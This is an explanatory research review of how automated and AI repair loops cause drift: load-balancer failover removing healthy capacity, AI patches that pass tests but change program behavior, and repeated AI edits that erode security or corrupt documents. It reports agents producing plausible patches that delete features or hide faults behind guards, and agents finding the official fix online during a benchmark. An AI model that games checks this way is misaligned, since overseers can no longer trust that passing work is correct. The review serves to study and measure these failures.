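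Repair can also sustain a failure by taking working machines out of service. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program monitored regular signals from each active server. If a server's signals stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement. After some servers crashed, the others became too busy to send their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the replacements started with too few other servers running and also became overloaded. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to start, and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the system always recovers.

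Something similar happened later in the AWS outage. Network settings for new machines were arriving late, so health checks failed on working parts of the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines. Automatic failover then removed this healthy capacity, which is a miscorrection, and customers' connections failed. The errors stopped after engineers turned off automatic failover. AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

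### Silent spread and loud outages

The outages and the storage failures both involve amplification, but the outages are not behavioral drift, because engineers noticed them and restored the intended behavior. A corrupted value that Redis has copied to every node sets off no alarm, because the system returns it as a normal answer. This is drift because the change lasts if nobody notices it. The Kafka failure could be classified either way. The crash of the followers blocked new messages but drew attention to the fault, while the deletion that let the system keep running lost the messages permanently.

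An outage could still cause lasting drift if an emergency change stays in place afterward. AWS engineers switched automatic failover back on after about four and a half hours, but a forgotten temporary setting would become part of how the system behaves.

### AI agents in operations

The automation at AWS follows fixed rules, but companies now also use AI agents to respond to failures. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes how three agents at the software company turn an alert into a proposed code change without routine human intervention. The description does not establish that this process is safe.

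*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on AWS's Kiro coding product, gives a more cautious example. When responses from an AI model began to stall one night, an agent wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and recommended a next step, and an engineer decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can restrict the rest. But a single change can take down a service, so the percentage is a poor measure of the possible damage. Both accounts come from companies describing their own systems, and AWS sells the product Somarouthu describes.

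Hochstein argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that an agent on call is a form of control automation and that agents may be the most complex software people have ever built, so he expects new kinds of incident. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that language models are extremely good at searching logs but still confuse correlation with causation when looking for an incident's root cause. In the load balancer failure, an agent with this weakness could have taken the failed health checks as proof that the machines were broken and removed the machines, as the fixed rules did.

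## Patches that pass the tests but change the program

The usual way to check a patching agent's work is to run the program's tests. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available checks, whether or not it is correct. In recent studies, between about a tenth and nearly half of the plausible patches from AI agents were wrong. Some fixed only part of the original bug. Others changed what the program does, and these can cause behavioral drift.

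### How a patching agent works

DARPA, a US defense research agency, held a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that found and patched security flaws in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code of all seven and found the same basic loop in each:

1. The system usually starts from an input that crashes the program and a crash report, which lists the functions that were running at the time.
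2. A language model searches the code for the cause and writes a change.
3. The system rebuilds the program and runs the crashing input again. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's own tests.
4. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. If every check passes, the system can submit the patch.

The agent keeps trying until the checks pass, so it can stop at any change that passes them. Running the crashing input again tests only one case. The project's tests cover more, but they usually passed while the bug was still in the program, so they probably don't cover that part of the code well. A patch that disables the faulty feature can pass both checks.

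Many repair tools produced such patches before language models. They tried large numbers of small edits and kept those that passed the tests, known as plausible patches. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug, as Wang, Pradel and Liu recount in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). In another study that year, Martinez and colleagues found that only 11 of 84 plausible patches were correct. Smith and colleagues found in *Is the cure worse than the disease?* (2015) that tests withheld from the repair tool help expose wrong patches.

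### A guard that rejects valid input

Language models write more sophisticated patches, but these can fail in a similar way. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. If one endpoint is a number and the other is text that contains a number, PHP is supposed to convert the text to a number, so range(9.9, '0') should count down from 9.9 in steps of one.

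A bug made the function treat some mixed pairs as two pieces of text. It then tried to read a value that wasn't text as if it were, and crashed. In simplified form, the faulty code worked like this:

```
if seems_to_be_text(start, end):     # wrong for some mixed pairs
    return text_range(start, end)    # crashes on a mixed pair
return number_range(start, end)
```

One possible patch adds a guard, which is a check placed just before the dangerous step:

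```
if seems_to_be_text(start, end):
    if not (is_text(start) and is_text(end)):
        raise ValueError             # the new guard
    return text_range(start, end)
return number_range(start, end)
```

PHP's developers instead corrected the condition that had caused the problem:

```
if is_text(start) and is_text(end):
    return text_range(start, end)
return number_range(start, end)
```

| Check | Guard | Developers' fix |
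|---|---|---|
| The reported crash, range(9.9, []) | No crash | No crash |
| PHP's existing tests | Pass | Pass |
| range(9.9, '0') | Error | Counts down from 9.9 |

Only the last check distinguishes the two patches, and it comes from a test the developers added with their fix, so an agent working on the bug earlier would not have had it. The guard also makes the mistake look intentional. A programmer or repair agent who later reads the code will find an explicit error for mixed pairs and could easily take it for PHP's policy, much as the agent in the invented shop did with the rounding rule.

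### How often plausible patches are wrong

To find wrong patches among the plausible ones, researchers need a stricter standard than the agent had. They can compare the patched program with the developers' own fixed version. Wang and colleagues did this for 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problem reports from Python projects. The benchmark runs only some of each project's test files, and running all of them showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong.

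The researchers then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one version of the program and fail with the other. It found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and estimated that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong.

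They could not decide about the other 51, because neither the problem report nor the project specified the behavior in question. In each case, the agent had settled an open question about the program differently from its developers. That may be harmless, but it can also change a program's behavior without anyone deciding to change it.

Studies of security bugs have mostly found higher error rates. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the 63 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, most of which the organizers had written by hand. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check. They rejected 38% of those from Anthropic's Claude Code and 46% of those from a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two of the stronger systems in the competition, Atlantis and Buttercup, had lower error rates, about 16% and 21%. A third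 finalist submitted no wrong patches. It filtered its patches strictly, partly by running each patched program on automatically generated inputs for five minutes, but Zhang and colleagues think the mix of bugs it patched also helped.

Newer models have reduced the problem. In February 2026, Team Atlanta, whose system Atlantis won the competition, repeated the test with ten combinations of agents and models. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of its plausible patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. Because the team reviewed all 630 patches by hand, it ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

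*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used harder bugs. In each of its 213 tasks, the cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent could not find it just by looking where the program had crashed. The researchers also moved old bugs into newer versions of the code and rewrote the code around them, because about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which the models may have memorized.

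A patch counted as a solution only if it stopped the original crash and related ones, passed the project's tests, and gave the same output as a correct version on harmless inputs. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but solved only 59.2%, so 81 of the 207 patches that stopped the crash were inadequate. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share solved only to 61.5%, so more attempts would probably not have helped much. The bugs were deliberately difficult, so these rates are likely worse than they would be for typical bugs.

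Le and colleagues at Northwestern University checked AI-written patches for 112 real bugs, from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, using the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest of three generations of Claude models stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on only about 61% of the bugs. Le and colleagues found that newer models were better at stopping crashes but only slightly better at passing these tests.

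This finding uses a different standard from Team Atlanta's results, which may explain why it seems to conflict with the clear progress they show. A maintainers' test can require a particular design choice that isn't in the bug report, so an agent might fail it with a reasonable patch. So some of the 39% are probably disagreements with the maintainers rather than errors.

The test setup also affects the results. Le and colleagues saw one agent find the official fix on the web within its first four actions, and another copy an earlier related fix from the project's history almost line for line. Telling agents how to build and test the program raised the share of crashes they stopped in C and C++ projects by about 20 percentage points. The benchmark also counted one correct fix as a failure because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file.

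### What the wrong patches change

A patch that fixes only part of a bug is a failed repair, but it leaves the rest of the program as it was. For drift, the important patches are those that change behavior that was correct. Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, counting some of them more than once:

| Problem with the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal functions of the program | 55 |
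| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak | 28 |
| Misused a function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

In the largest group, several agents correctly added a missing check but also made the function stop early, so it skipped work it should have done. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to an image library that stopped a crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another patch, to a program that unpacks archives, was supposed to block links to forbidden locations, but it also changed permitted links from relative addresses to absolute ones, which can break if someone moves the files.

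Agents also seem more likely to change too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined, the difference came from something the agent had changed and the developers had left alone, while in only 4 it came from a change the agent had left out. Of the 22 patches they judged wrong, 8 were wrong because of an extra change.

Overly broad guards like the one in the PHP example were less common in PatchBench than narrow ones. About half of Codex's 81 inadequate patches added a local check that blocked the reported crash but not related ones. Outright deletion also still occurs, as when Buttercup prevented a crash in nDPI, a tool for analyzing network traffic, by removing the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

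Some patches hide a fault without fixing it. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. For one kind of call, it used the wrong threshold and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then crashed because it got a single value instead of a list.

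The developers corrected the threshold. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still failed to pack the arguments. If the first argument is a list, mruby treats it as the full set of arguments and returns a wrong result without any error. After the patch, a repair loop that looks for crashes is less likely to find the fault.

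Such errors are easy to miss even with good tests. When Shen and colleagues stopped comparing outputs on harmless inputs but kept all their other checks, the share of tasks that counted as solved rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points, from 45.3% to about 53%. So roughly one in seven of the patches that passed the other checks gave a different output from the correct version. The researchers reviewed all 18 of Codex's patches in this group and found that every one was wrong. Even among the Codex patches that passed the full set of checks, about 7% left the cause partly unfixed.

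### A wrong diagnosis carried into the patch

The agents in these studies generally worked from genuine reports of the fault. In practice, a report may attribute the fault to the wrong part of the program. FLAWED, a study of AI-written security patches by Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password, included such cases. They chose six vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, in software that included Linux and Google Chrome. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

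Mierczuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches under three sets of working conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. They combined these with nine prompts per vulnerability, some of which contained wrong information. Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability. After excluding 400 attempts in which an agent had apparently looked for the official fix, the researchers had 6,080 patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

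| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other significant changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some patches in the middle row rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and others subtly changed how the program interpreted expressions. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were also fragile, because they blocked one route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place, where an attacker might reach it by another route.

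Clean fixes made up 31% of patches when the prompt contained only carefully checked information about the vulnerability and its fix, but only 15% when the information was wrong about the cause or the fix. A corrupted diagnosis therefore often carried over into the patch.

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits strongly criticized the study in a response titled *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to the summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), the firm objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the agents ran only at default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches it counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Wheeler adds that news reports often omitted that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities.

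Trail of Bits is not a neutral critic of the FLAWED paper, which uses two patches from the company's own project to illustrate the limits of AI patching. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes that project, a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Other critics found different faults. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, points out arithmetic errors in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* and objects to the FLAWED paper's claim that very little earlier research existed.

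1Password replied that it had tried to model realistic constraints on developers, such as default settings, limited budgets and wrong information. It acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and said a useful next question was whether stronger verification would change the results. It has published all the patches for others to examine, and updated the paper on October 26.

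The 86% and the 26% are compatible because a patch can block the supplied exploit and still leave another way in or break something else. Similarly, Codex stopped 97% of the crashes in PatchBench but solved 59% of the tasks. The grading is another reason to treat the 26% with caution, because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and the researchers averaged their grades.

The 26% figure is therefore unreliable as a general estimate of how well AI fixes vulnerabilities, and it is probably too low. The comparison between correct and wrong information is more reliable, because the misleading prompts that Trail of Bits criticized are necessary for it and the same models graded the patches in both groups. But the comparison covers only six vulnerabilities, and success rates varied widely among them.

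### Human fixes as a baseline

Developers also write bad patches. Yin and colleagues studied these in *How do fixes become bugs?* in 2011, before AI agents wrote patches. Recent studies can't easily show whether agents do worse than people, because they mostly use a human fix as the standard of correctness. Le and colleagues, for example, included a bug only if the developers' own patch passed every check, so the human success rate in their data is 100% by design.

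Shen and colleagues checked the developers' patches before using them. They dropped tasks whose patches did not remove the cause of the vulnerability. More often, a patch fixed the cause but also contained unrelated changes, which the researchers took out. PatchBench therefore compares agents with selected and corrected human work, not with a developer's typical first attempt.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, makes a similar objection to FLAWED, which has no human success rate to set beside its 26%. Ottenheimer points out that the paper does discuss human fixes to two programs, and that both were defective. The Linux maintainers' fix contained an off-by-one error. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which allowed any client to crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a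 rate, but they show that an official fix is not always a safe reference.

A fair comparison would give developers who had not seen the official fixes the same bugs and information as the agents, and apply the same checks to their patches. Until someone does this on a large scale, the error rates are evidence that agents' patches need careful review, but not that human patches need less. That review can take a lot of work. Wheeler quotes Mierczuk and colleagues, who argue that anyone who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one.

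### From one patch to drift

These studies examine one patch at a time, so they measure how often a repair adds an error, which is the first step of accumulation, but not what happens to the error afterward. If one plausible patch in ten wrongly changed a program's behavior, and the errors were independent, ten patches would include at least one such change about 65% of the time, and a hundred would include about ten on average.

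Far fewer wrong patches could remain, because users complain, engineers revert bad patches, and later repairs may remove some of the errors. The damage could also be greater if later repairs build on a wrong patch. Only experiments that repair the same code several times can measure these effects.

FLAWED comes closer to testing amplification because it planted an error in the diagnosis and compared the results with those from correct information. The planted error clearly affected the patches. But a wrong sentence in a prompt and a wrong line of code can't be measured in the same unit, so the results don't give an amplification factor. The study also had no later cycle in which the error could shrink or grow.

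Single patches give some evidence of bias, which matters more than random error over many repairs. If an agent tends to respond to a crash by adding a check where it occurs, the program could gradually reject more valid inputs, and the checks could hide more of the original faults. The narrow guards in PatchBench and the extra changes that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with this, but neither study followed a program over time.

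Le and colleagues describe how such a bias could spread beyond one program. Developers increasingly train new models on records of agents whose patches passed a benchmark's checks. Every wrong patch that passes becomes an example for the next model to imitate, and that model may then write similar patches in many other projects. This would amplify the bias, but Le and colleagues inferred it from how training works and did not test it.

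## Repeated repair of the same code or document

Several studies have had AI models revise the same program or document many times and measured the result after each round. New errors usually built up, although later rounds reversed some of them and the work often improved in other ways. None of the repair studies planted an error and compared the outcome with a control run, so they are better evidence about accumulation than about amplification.

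### Security over ten rounds of revision

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java samples in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised each sample ten times without human intervention between rounds, always starting from its previous version. In separate runs, the prompts asked for faster code, new features, better security or just an improvement. The researchers examined every version by hand and with static analysis, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

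| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code | 124 | 37 |
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |

The study is best known for the 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds that its abstract reports. Later papers often quote the figure as an increase in all vulnerabilities. The paper doesn't give the round-by-round counts of critical vulnerabilities needed to confirm it. The original code had none, so the increase must be measured from a later version.

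The averages for all severities are more informative. Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The average rose by 2.6 between the first two periods and by only 1.5 between the last two, although Shukla and colleagues describe an acceleration in later rounds.

Most of this was not repair, since a request for new features gives a model many chances to add flaws. The request for better security comes closest to a repair loop, and it led to the fewest vulnerabilities. About 27% of those rounds improved security overall, and most of these improvements came in the first three rounds. Later rounds added subtler flaws, for example when the model replaced standard encryption functions with its own. The code ended up less secure than it was at the start.

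In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 small programs in Python and Java. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, producing 96 chains of versions. In 43.7% of the chains, the last version had more vulnerabilities than the original. The share was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to improve security.

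These figures include minor vulnerabilities. When Chen and colleagues tested three other models and counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains got worse. The average number of these vulnerabilities per program rose by 0.13 with GPT-5 Nano, barely changed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell by 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3. The share of chains that got worse can therefore look alarming even when the average does not rise, because it leaves out the chains that improved.

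### How a gate can add hidden damage

A validator can run static analysis after every round and reject flagged changes, but it misses damage that matches none of its patterns. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked the model to simplify a program, and the model deleted a function that checked user input. The remaining code contained no known dangerous pattern, so two static analysis tools reported nothing. In another example, the model was asked to improve performance and replaced specific error handling with code that silently discarded every error.

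The researchers compared several safeguards using GPT-5 Nano. To measure hidden damage, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the first and last versions for security flaws. They did not feed these reviews back into the loop.

| Safeguard | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities in static analysis | Chains with more security flaws in the model's review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
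| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Static analysis | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and static analysis | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

With the static analysis gate, the loop's own check showed no chain getting worse, but the review found hidden damage in more chains than without a gate. Selection could explain this. Suppose that out of 100 proposed changes, 20 have a flaw the gate detects, 10 have a hidden flaw and 70 are fine. Without a gate, 10% of the installed changes have a hidden flaw. If the gate rejects the 20 and the model tries again each time until a change passes, the share rises to 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. If the loop keeps the old version after a rejection, the gate adds no hidden flaws.

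Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the model treats a passed scan as proof of safety and so attempts larger changes. They did not test this, and their data offer little support for it. The model added and deleted about 71,300 lines in total with the gate and about 72,000 without it.

The increase may also be due to chance. The percentages fit a total of 96 chains per safeguard, which would mean that hidden damage rose from 12 chains to 20. Combining the gate with tests produced no increase. The experiment is therefore good evidence that static analysis does not prevent hidden damage, but weak evidence that it causes more.

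Their remedy, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, first lists the parts of a program that protect it, such as input and permission checks. Each change must then pass the tests, add no vulnerability that static analysis can detect, stay within a size limit and leave the listed protections in place. After a rejection, the system records what went wrong and gives this record to the model before its next attempt. If the attempts run out, the system keeps the old version.

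This reduced hidden damage to 2.1% of chains, or about 2 out of 96, a reduction too large to put down to chance. But it also meant that the system completed only 77% of the requested changes. After a rejection, 53% of attempts succeeded when the system had records of earlier failures, compared with 23% without them.

### Repairing infrastructure code

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied a loop that does receive feedback from a validator. Models wrote code for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, storage and permissions from a written description. The program Checkov then tested the code against security rules, such as a requirement to encrypt stored data. The loop sent any errors back to the model for up to five rounds of repair.

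The researchers used 458 requests, two models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large) and several prompts and settings. This produced 5,968 timelines, each following one request from the first version of the code to the last. They looked for regressions, meaning checks that passed before a repair and failed after it.

One check can apply to several parts of the same code, so regressions were counted in two ways. Suppose two storage areas are encrypted, and a repair removes encryption from one of them. The broad count includes this as a regression. The strict count does not, because the encryption check still passes for the other storage area.

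| | Broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with a regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Repair rounds with a regression | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Total regressions | 2,639 | 282 |
| Regressions later corrected | 36.6% | 44.0% |

Agyekum and Santos treat the strict count as the defensible one and attribute most of the difference between the counts to measurement. But the unencrypted storage area in the example is a real loss, and an attacker needs only one such area. The true rate probably lies somewhere between the two counts. The choice of count can also eliminate a difference between models. When the system supplied the models with relevant documentation, 33% to 41% of Mistral's timelines had a regression on the broad count, compared with 2% to 5% of Gemini's. Neither model had any regressions on the strict count.

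The share of repair rounds with regressions is a better measure of what a repair does than the share of timelines with regressions. Only 4,440 rounds in the study had check results from before and after the repair, fewer than one per timeline, so many timelines had no measured repair that could have caused a regression. On the broad count, about a quarter of repair rounds broke a check that had passed.

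In 79% of the rounds with a regression, the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks of code, which could remove security settings. The model changed an average of 140 lines in rounds with a regression, compared with 54 in other rounds. The feedback listed the current errors but not the checks that the last version had passed, so the model had no direct warning about what it might break.

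Over a third of the regressions later disappeared, usually in the next round. That share may understate the loop's ability to recover, because regressions in the last round could not be corrected. But some corrections did not last, and in 28.5% of timelines at least one check switched back and forth between passing and failing. Every such switch includes a regression, so this figure must come from a looser count than the 13.8%.

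These results come from older models and a single run of each setup, and newer models may preserve working code better. Agyekum and Santos also never checked their automatic sorting of causes against human judgment.

### Why the best result so far hides losses

Earlier studies of infrastructure code reported the best score that each loop had reached up to a given round, which can't fall even if the code gets worse. For example, if successive versions of a program pass 24, 27, 25 and 22 of 30 checks, the best-so-far scores are 24, 27, 27 and 27.

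Reporting the best score is reasonable if the system saves every version and installs the best one. If it installs the last version, the reported score is 27 but the running program passes only 22 checks. Even the best version may contain damage the validator can't detect, because the system relies on the validator to choose it.

Each version's score is less misleading, but an average can still hide losses when gains elsewhere outweigh them. In the Terraform study, the average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three rounds, even though between 23% and 30% of repairs in those rounds broke something that had worked.

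The average peaked at 83.4% after four rounds and fell to 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos present this dip as a harm that best-so-far scores conceal, but it may have another cause. A timeline ended once its code passed every check, and the number of timelines fell from 1,393 to 1,029 between those rounds. The remaining code was probably harder to repair, which could lower the average even if no check regressed. Researchers would need to follow the same timelines through both rounds to separate the two effects.

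### Local and project-wide repairs

The size of a repair also seems to matter. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, built three versions of a course management web application, in Python, JavaScript and PHP. They contained 26 known vulnerabilities in total and initially passed all their functional tests. Two models, ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5, tried to fix each vulnerability and tried once more if the first attempt failed.

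The first attempts fixed 16 of the 52 cases (26 for each model) and broke no functional tests. Second attempts raised the total to 40, but three functional tests that had passed now failed. Cheng counted 37 cases as both secure and working. The second round was clearly worthwhile despite these failures.

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, then compared repairs to a whole project, to one group of related features and to a single file. After each repair, the loop ran functional tests and tried to exploit the vulnerabilities again. It allowed up to four rounds. These are the results for ChatGPT-5:

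| Scope of the repair | Cases | Secure and working after one round | Secure and working within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One group of features | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One file | 20 | 17 | 20 |

GLM-5, which Cheng tested only on single files, fixed 18 of 20 in one round and the other two in the second.

Some damage from the broader repairs was hard to undo. The PHP project passed all its functional tests at first. None passed after the first repair, and three more rounds restored none of them, although the known exploits had stopped working by the second round. In one group of PHP features, half the functional tests failed for three rounds, and then all passed in the fourth. The validator detected the damage in both cases, but the loop reversed it in only one.

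The comparison does not isolate the effect of scope. For a single file, the model received the vulnerability and a test that exploited it, while for broader repairs it had to find the vulnerabilities itself. A whole project also contained about eight vulnerabilities, and the model had to fix them all to succeed. If each fix had an independent 85% chance of success, all eight would succeed about 27% of the time. One of the three projects succeeded at the first attempt, which is close to that rate, but three projects are too few to estimate a rate reliably. One of the two projects that eventually succeeded is also doubtful, because its exploit tests ended in errors.

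### Routine edits to documents

The largest experiment on repeated editing used edits that a model should be able to reverse exactly, rather than repairs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, music notation and programming. In one task from its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original.

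Each pair of edits counts as two interactions. The researchers ran ten pairs in a row, so that the output of one became the input of the next, and compared the document with the original after each pair. They used separate scoring rules for each field, so that a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter lowered a recipe's score, but a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms did not. The three best models, all current when the paper appeared in April 2026, scored as follows:

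| Interactions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| 20 | 80.9% | 73.1% | 71.5% |

On average, these models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content after 20 interactions. That equals a constant loss of 1.4% per interaction, compounded (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75), but the actual rate fell from about 2.5% per interaction for the first pair of edits to 0.4% for the last. If the initial rate had continued, only about 60% of the content would have been intact at the end. The models still lost content in longer tests. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%.

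The average also describes individual documents poorly, because the models often completed one pair of edits almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in the next. These large failures caused between 81% and 86% of the total loss for the three best models. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of the runs had no such failure in 20 interactions. A user who checked a few early edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

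When weaker models made errors, they mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept the content but made it wrong. Missing content is easier to notice than incorrect content, so a better model's errors may be fewer but harder to find.

Python files were an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of their content. Python is the field closest to a patching agent's work, so the 25% average probably overstates the damage such an agent would do by editing alone. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Reorganizing a whole document was harder than making local edits, which fits the losses from restructuring in the Terraform study.

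Models also scored lower on longer documents, and the gap widened with more interactions. Every additional 1,000 tokens (about 750 English words) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Giving four OpenAI models tools to edit files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points, although Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and more advanced agents might do better.

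These results resemble a control run because they measure what editing does when there is no fault to fix. But DELEGATE-52 has no validator to reject bad edits, and each edit starts from the latest version, as in Rule 4 of Deming's funnel experiment. A repair loop that tests each change or compares it with a saved original should lose less. Newer models probably also do better. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, and the two versions tested are only 16 months apart.

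### Accumulation or amplification

Most of these results look like accumulation. If existing errors caused more and more new ones, the damage would grow faster over time. But in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, the number of vulnerabilities grew more slowly in later rounds, and so did the loss of content in DELEGATE-52. In the Terraform study, the share of repairs that broke something was 23% in the first round, peaked at 30% in the third and fell to 21% in the fifth. That study also shows some decay, since later rounds corrected more than a third of the regressions.

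Slower growth doesn't rule out amplification. A document can't lose more than all its content, so its score must eventually fall more slowly even if each error causes others. A more direct test is to plant an error, as *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) did in chains of language models that each restated a message for the next. With a weak model, an error present after three steps was still there after six in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format of the message. But these models were relaying the message, not repairing it, and the study measured only whether the planted error remained, not whether it had caused others.

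Shukla and colleagues describe a possible case of amplification. A database program started with a standard protection that kept user input separate from commands. In the second round, the model removed this protection while simplifying the code. In the fourth, it began building commands by joining pieces of text, and by the tenth the program had several flaws that could let an attacker insert commands. The first change may have made the later ones more likely, but the model might have made them anyway.

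Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a program's complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. The correlation remained after they accounted for the number of rounds and the type of request. If repairs make code more complex, and complex code is harder to repair safely, each repair could raise the risk of the next. But the correlation could also simply reflect program size, since a larger program has more places where a flaw can occur.

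## Language models that critique and revise their own answers

In a self-critique loop, the language model that wrote an answer also criticizes and revises it, sometimes for several rounds. *Self-Refine* (2023), an early study of this loop, reports that when revision failed to improve an answer, the usual reason was wrong criticism, not faulty rewriting.

Several early studies reported large gains on reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the loop once the model reached a correct answer, so a revision could never break one. They ran the loop with and without this help on grade-school math problems:

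| Model | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

GPT-4's decline amounts to 13 questions in a sample of 200, so its exact size is uncertain. But accuracy also fell for every model on commonsense questions, where GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the request to look for problems made the model more likely to choose them.

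They also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task from *Self-Refine*, the model got fuller instructions only when it reviewed its work. With full instructions from the start, it scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

### Keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones

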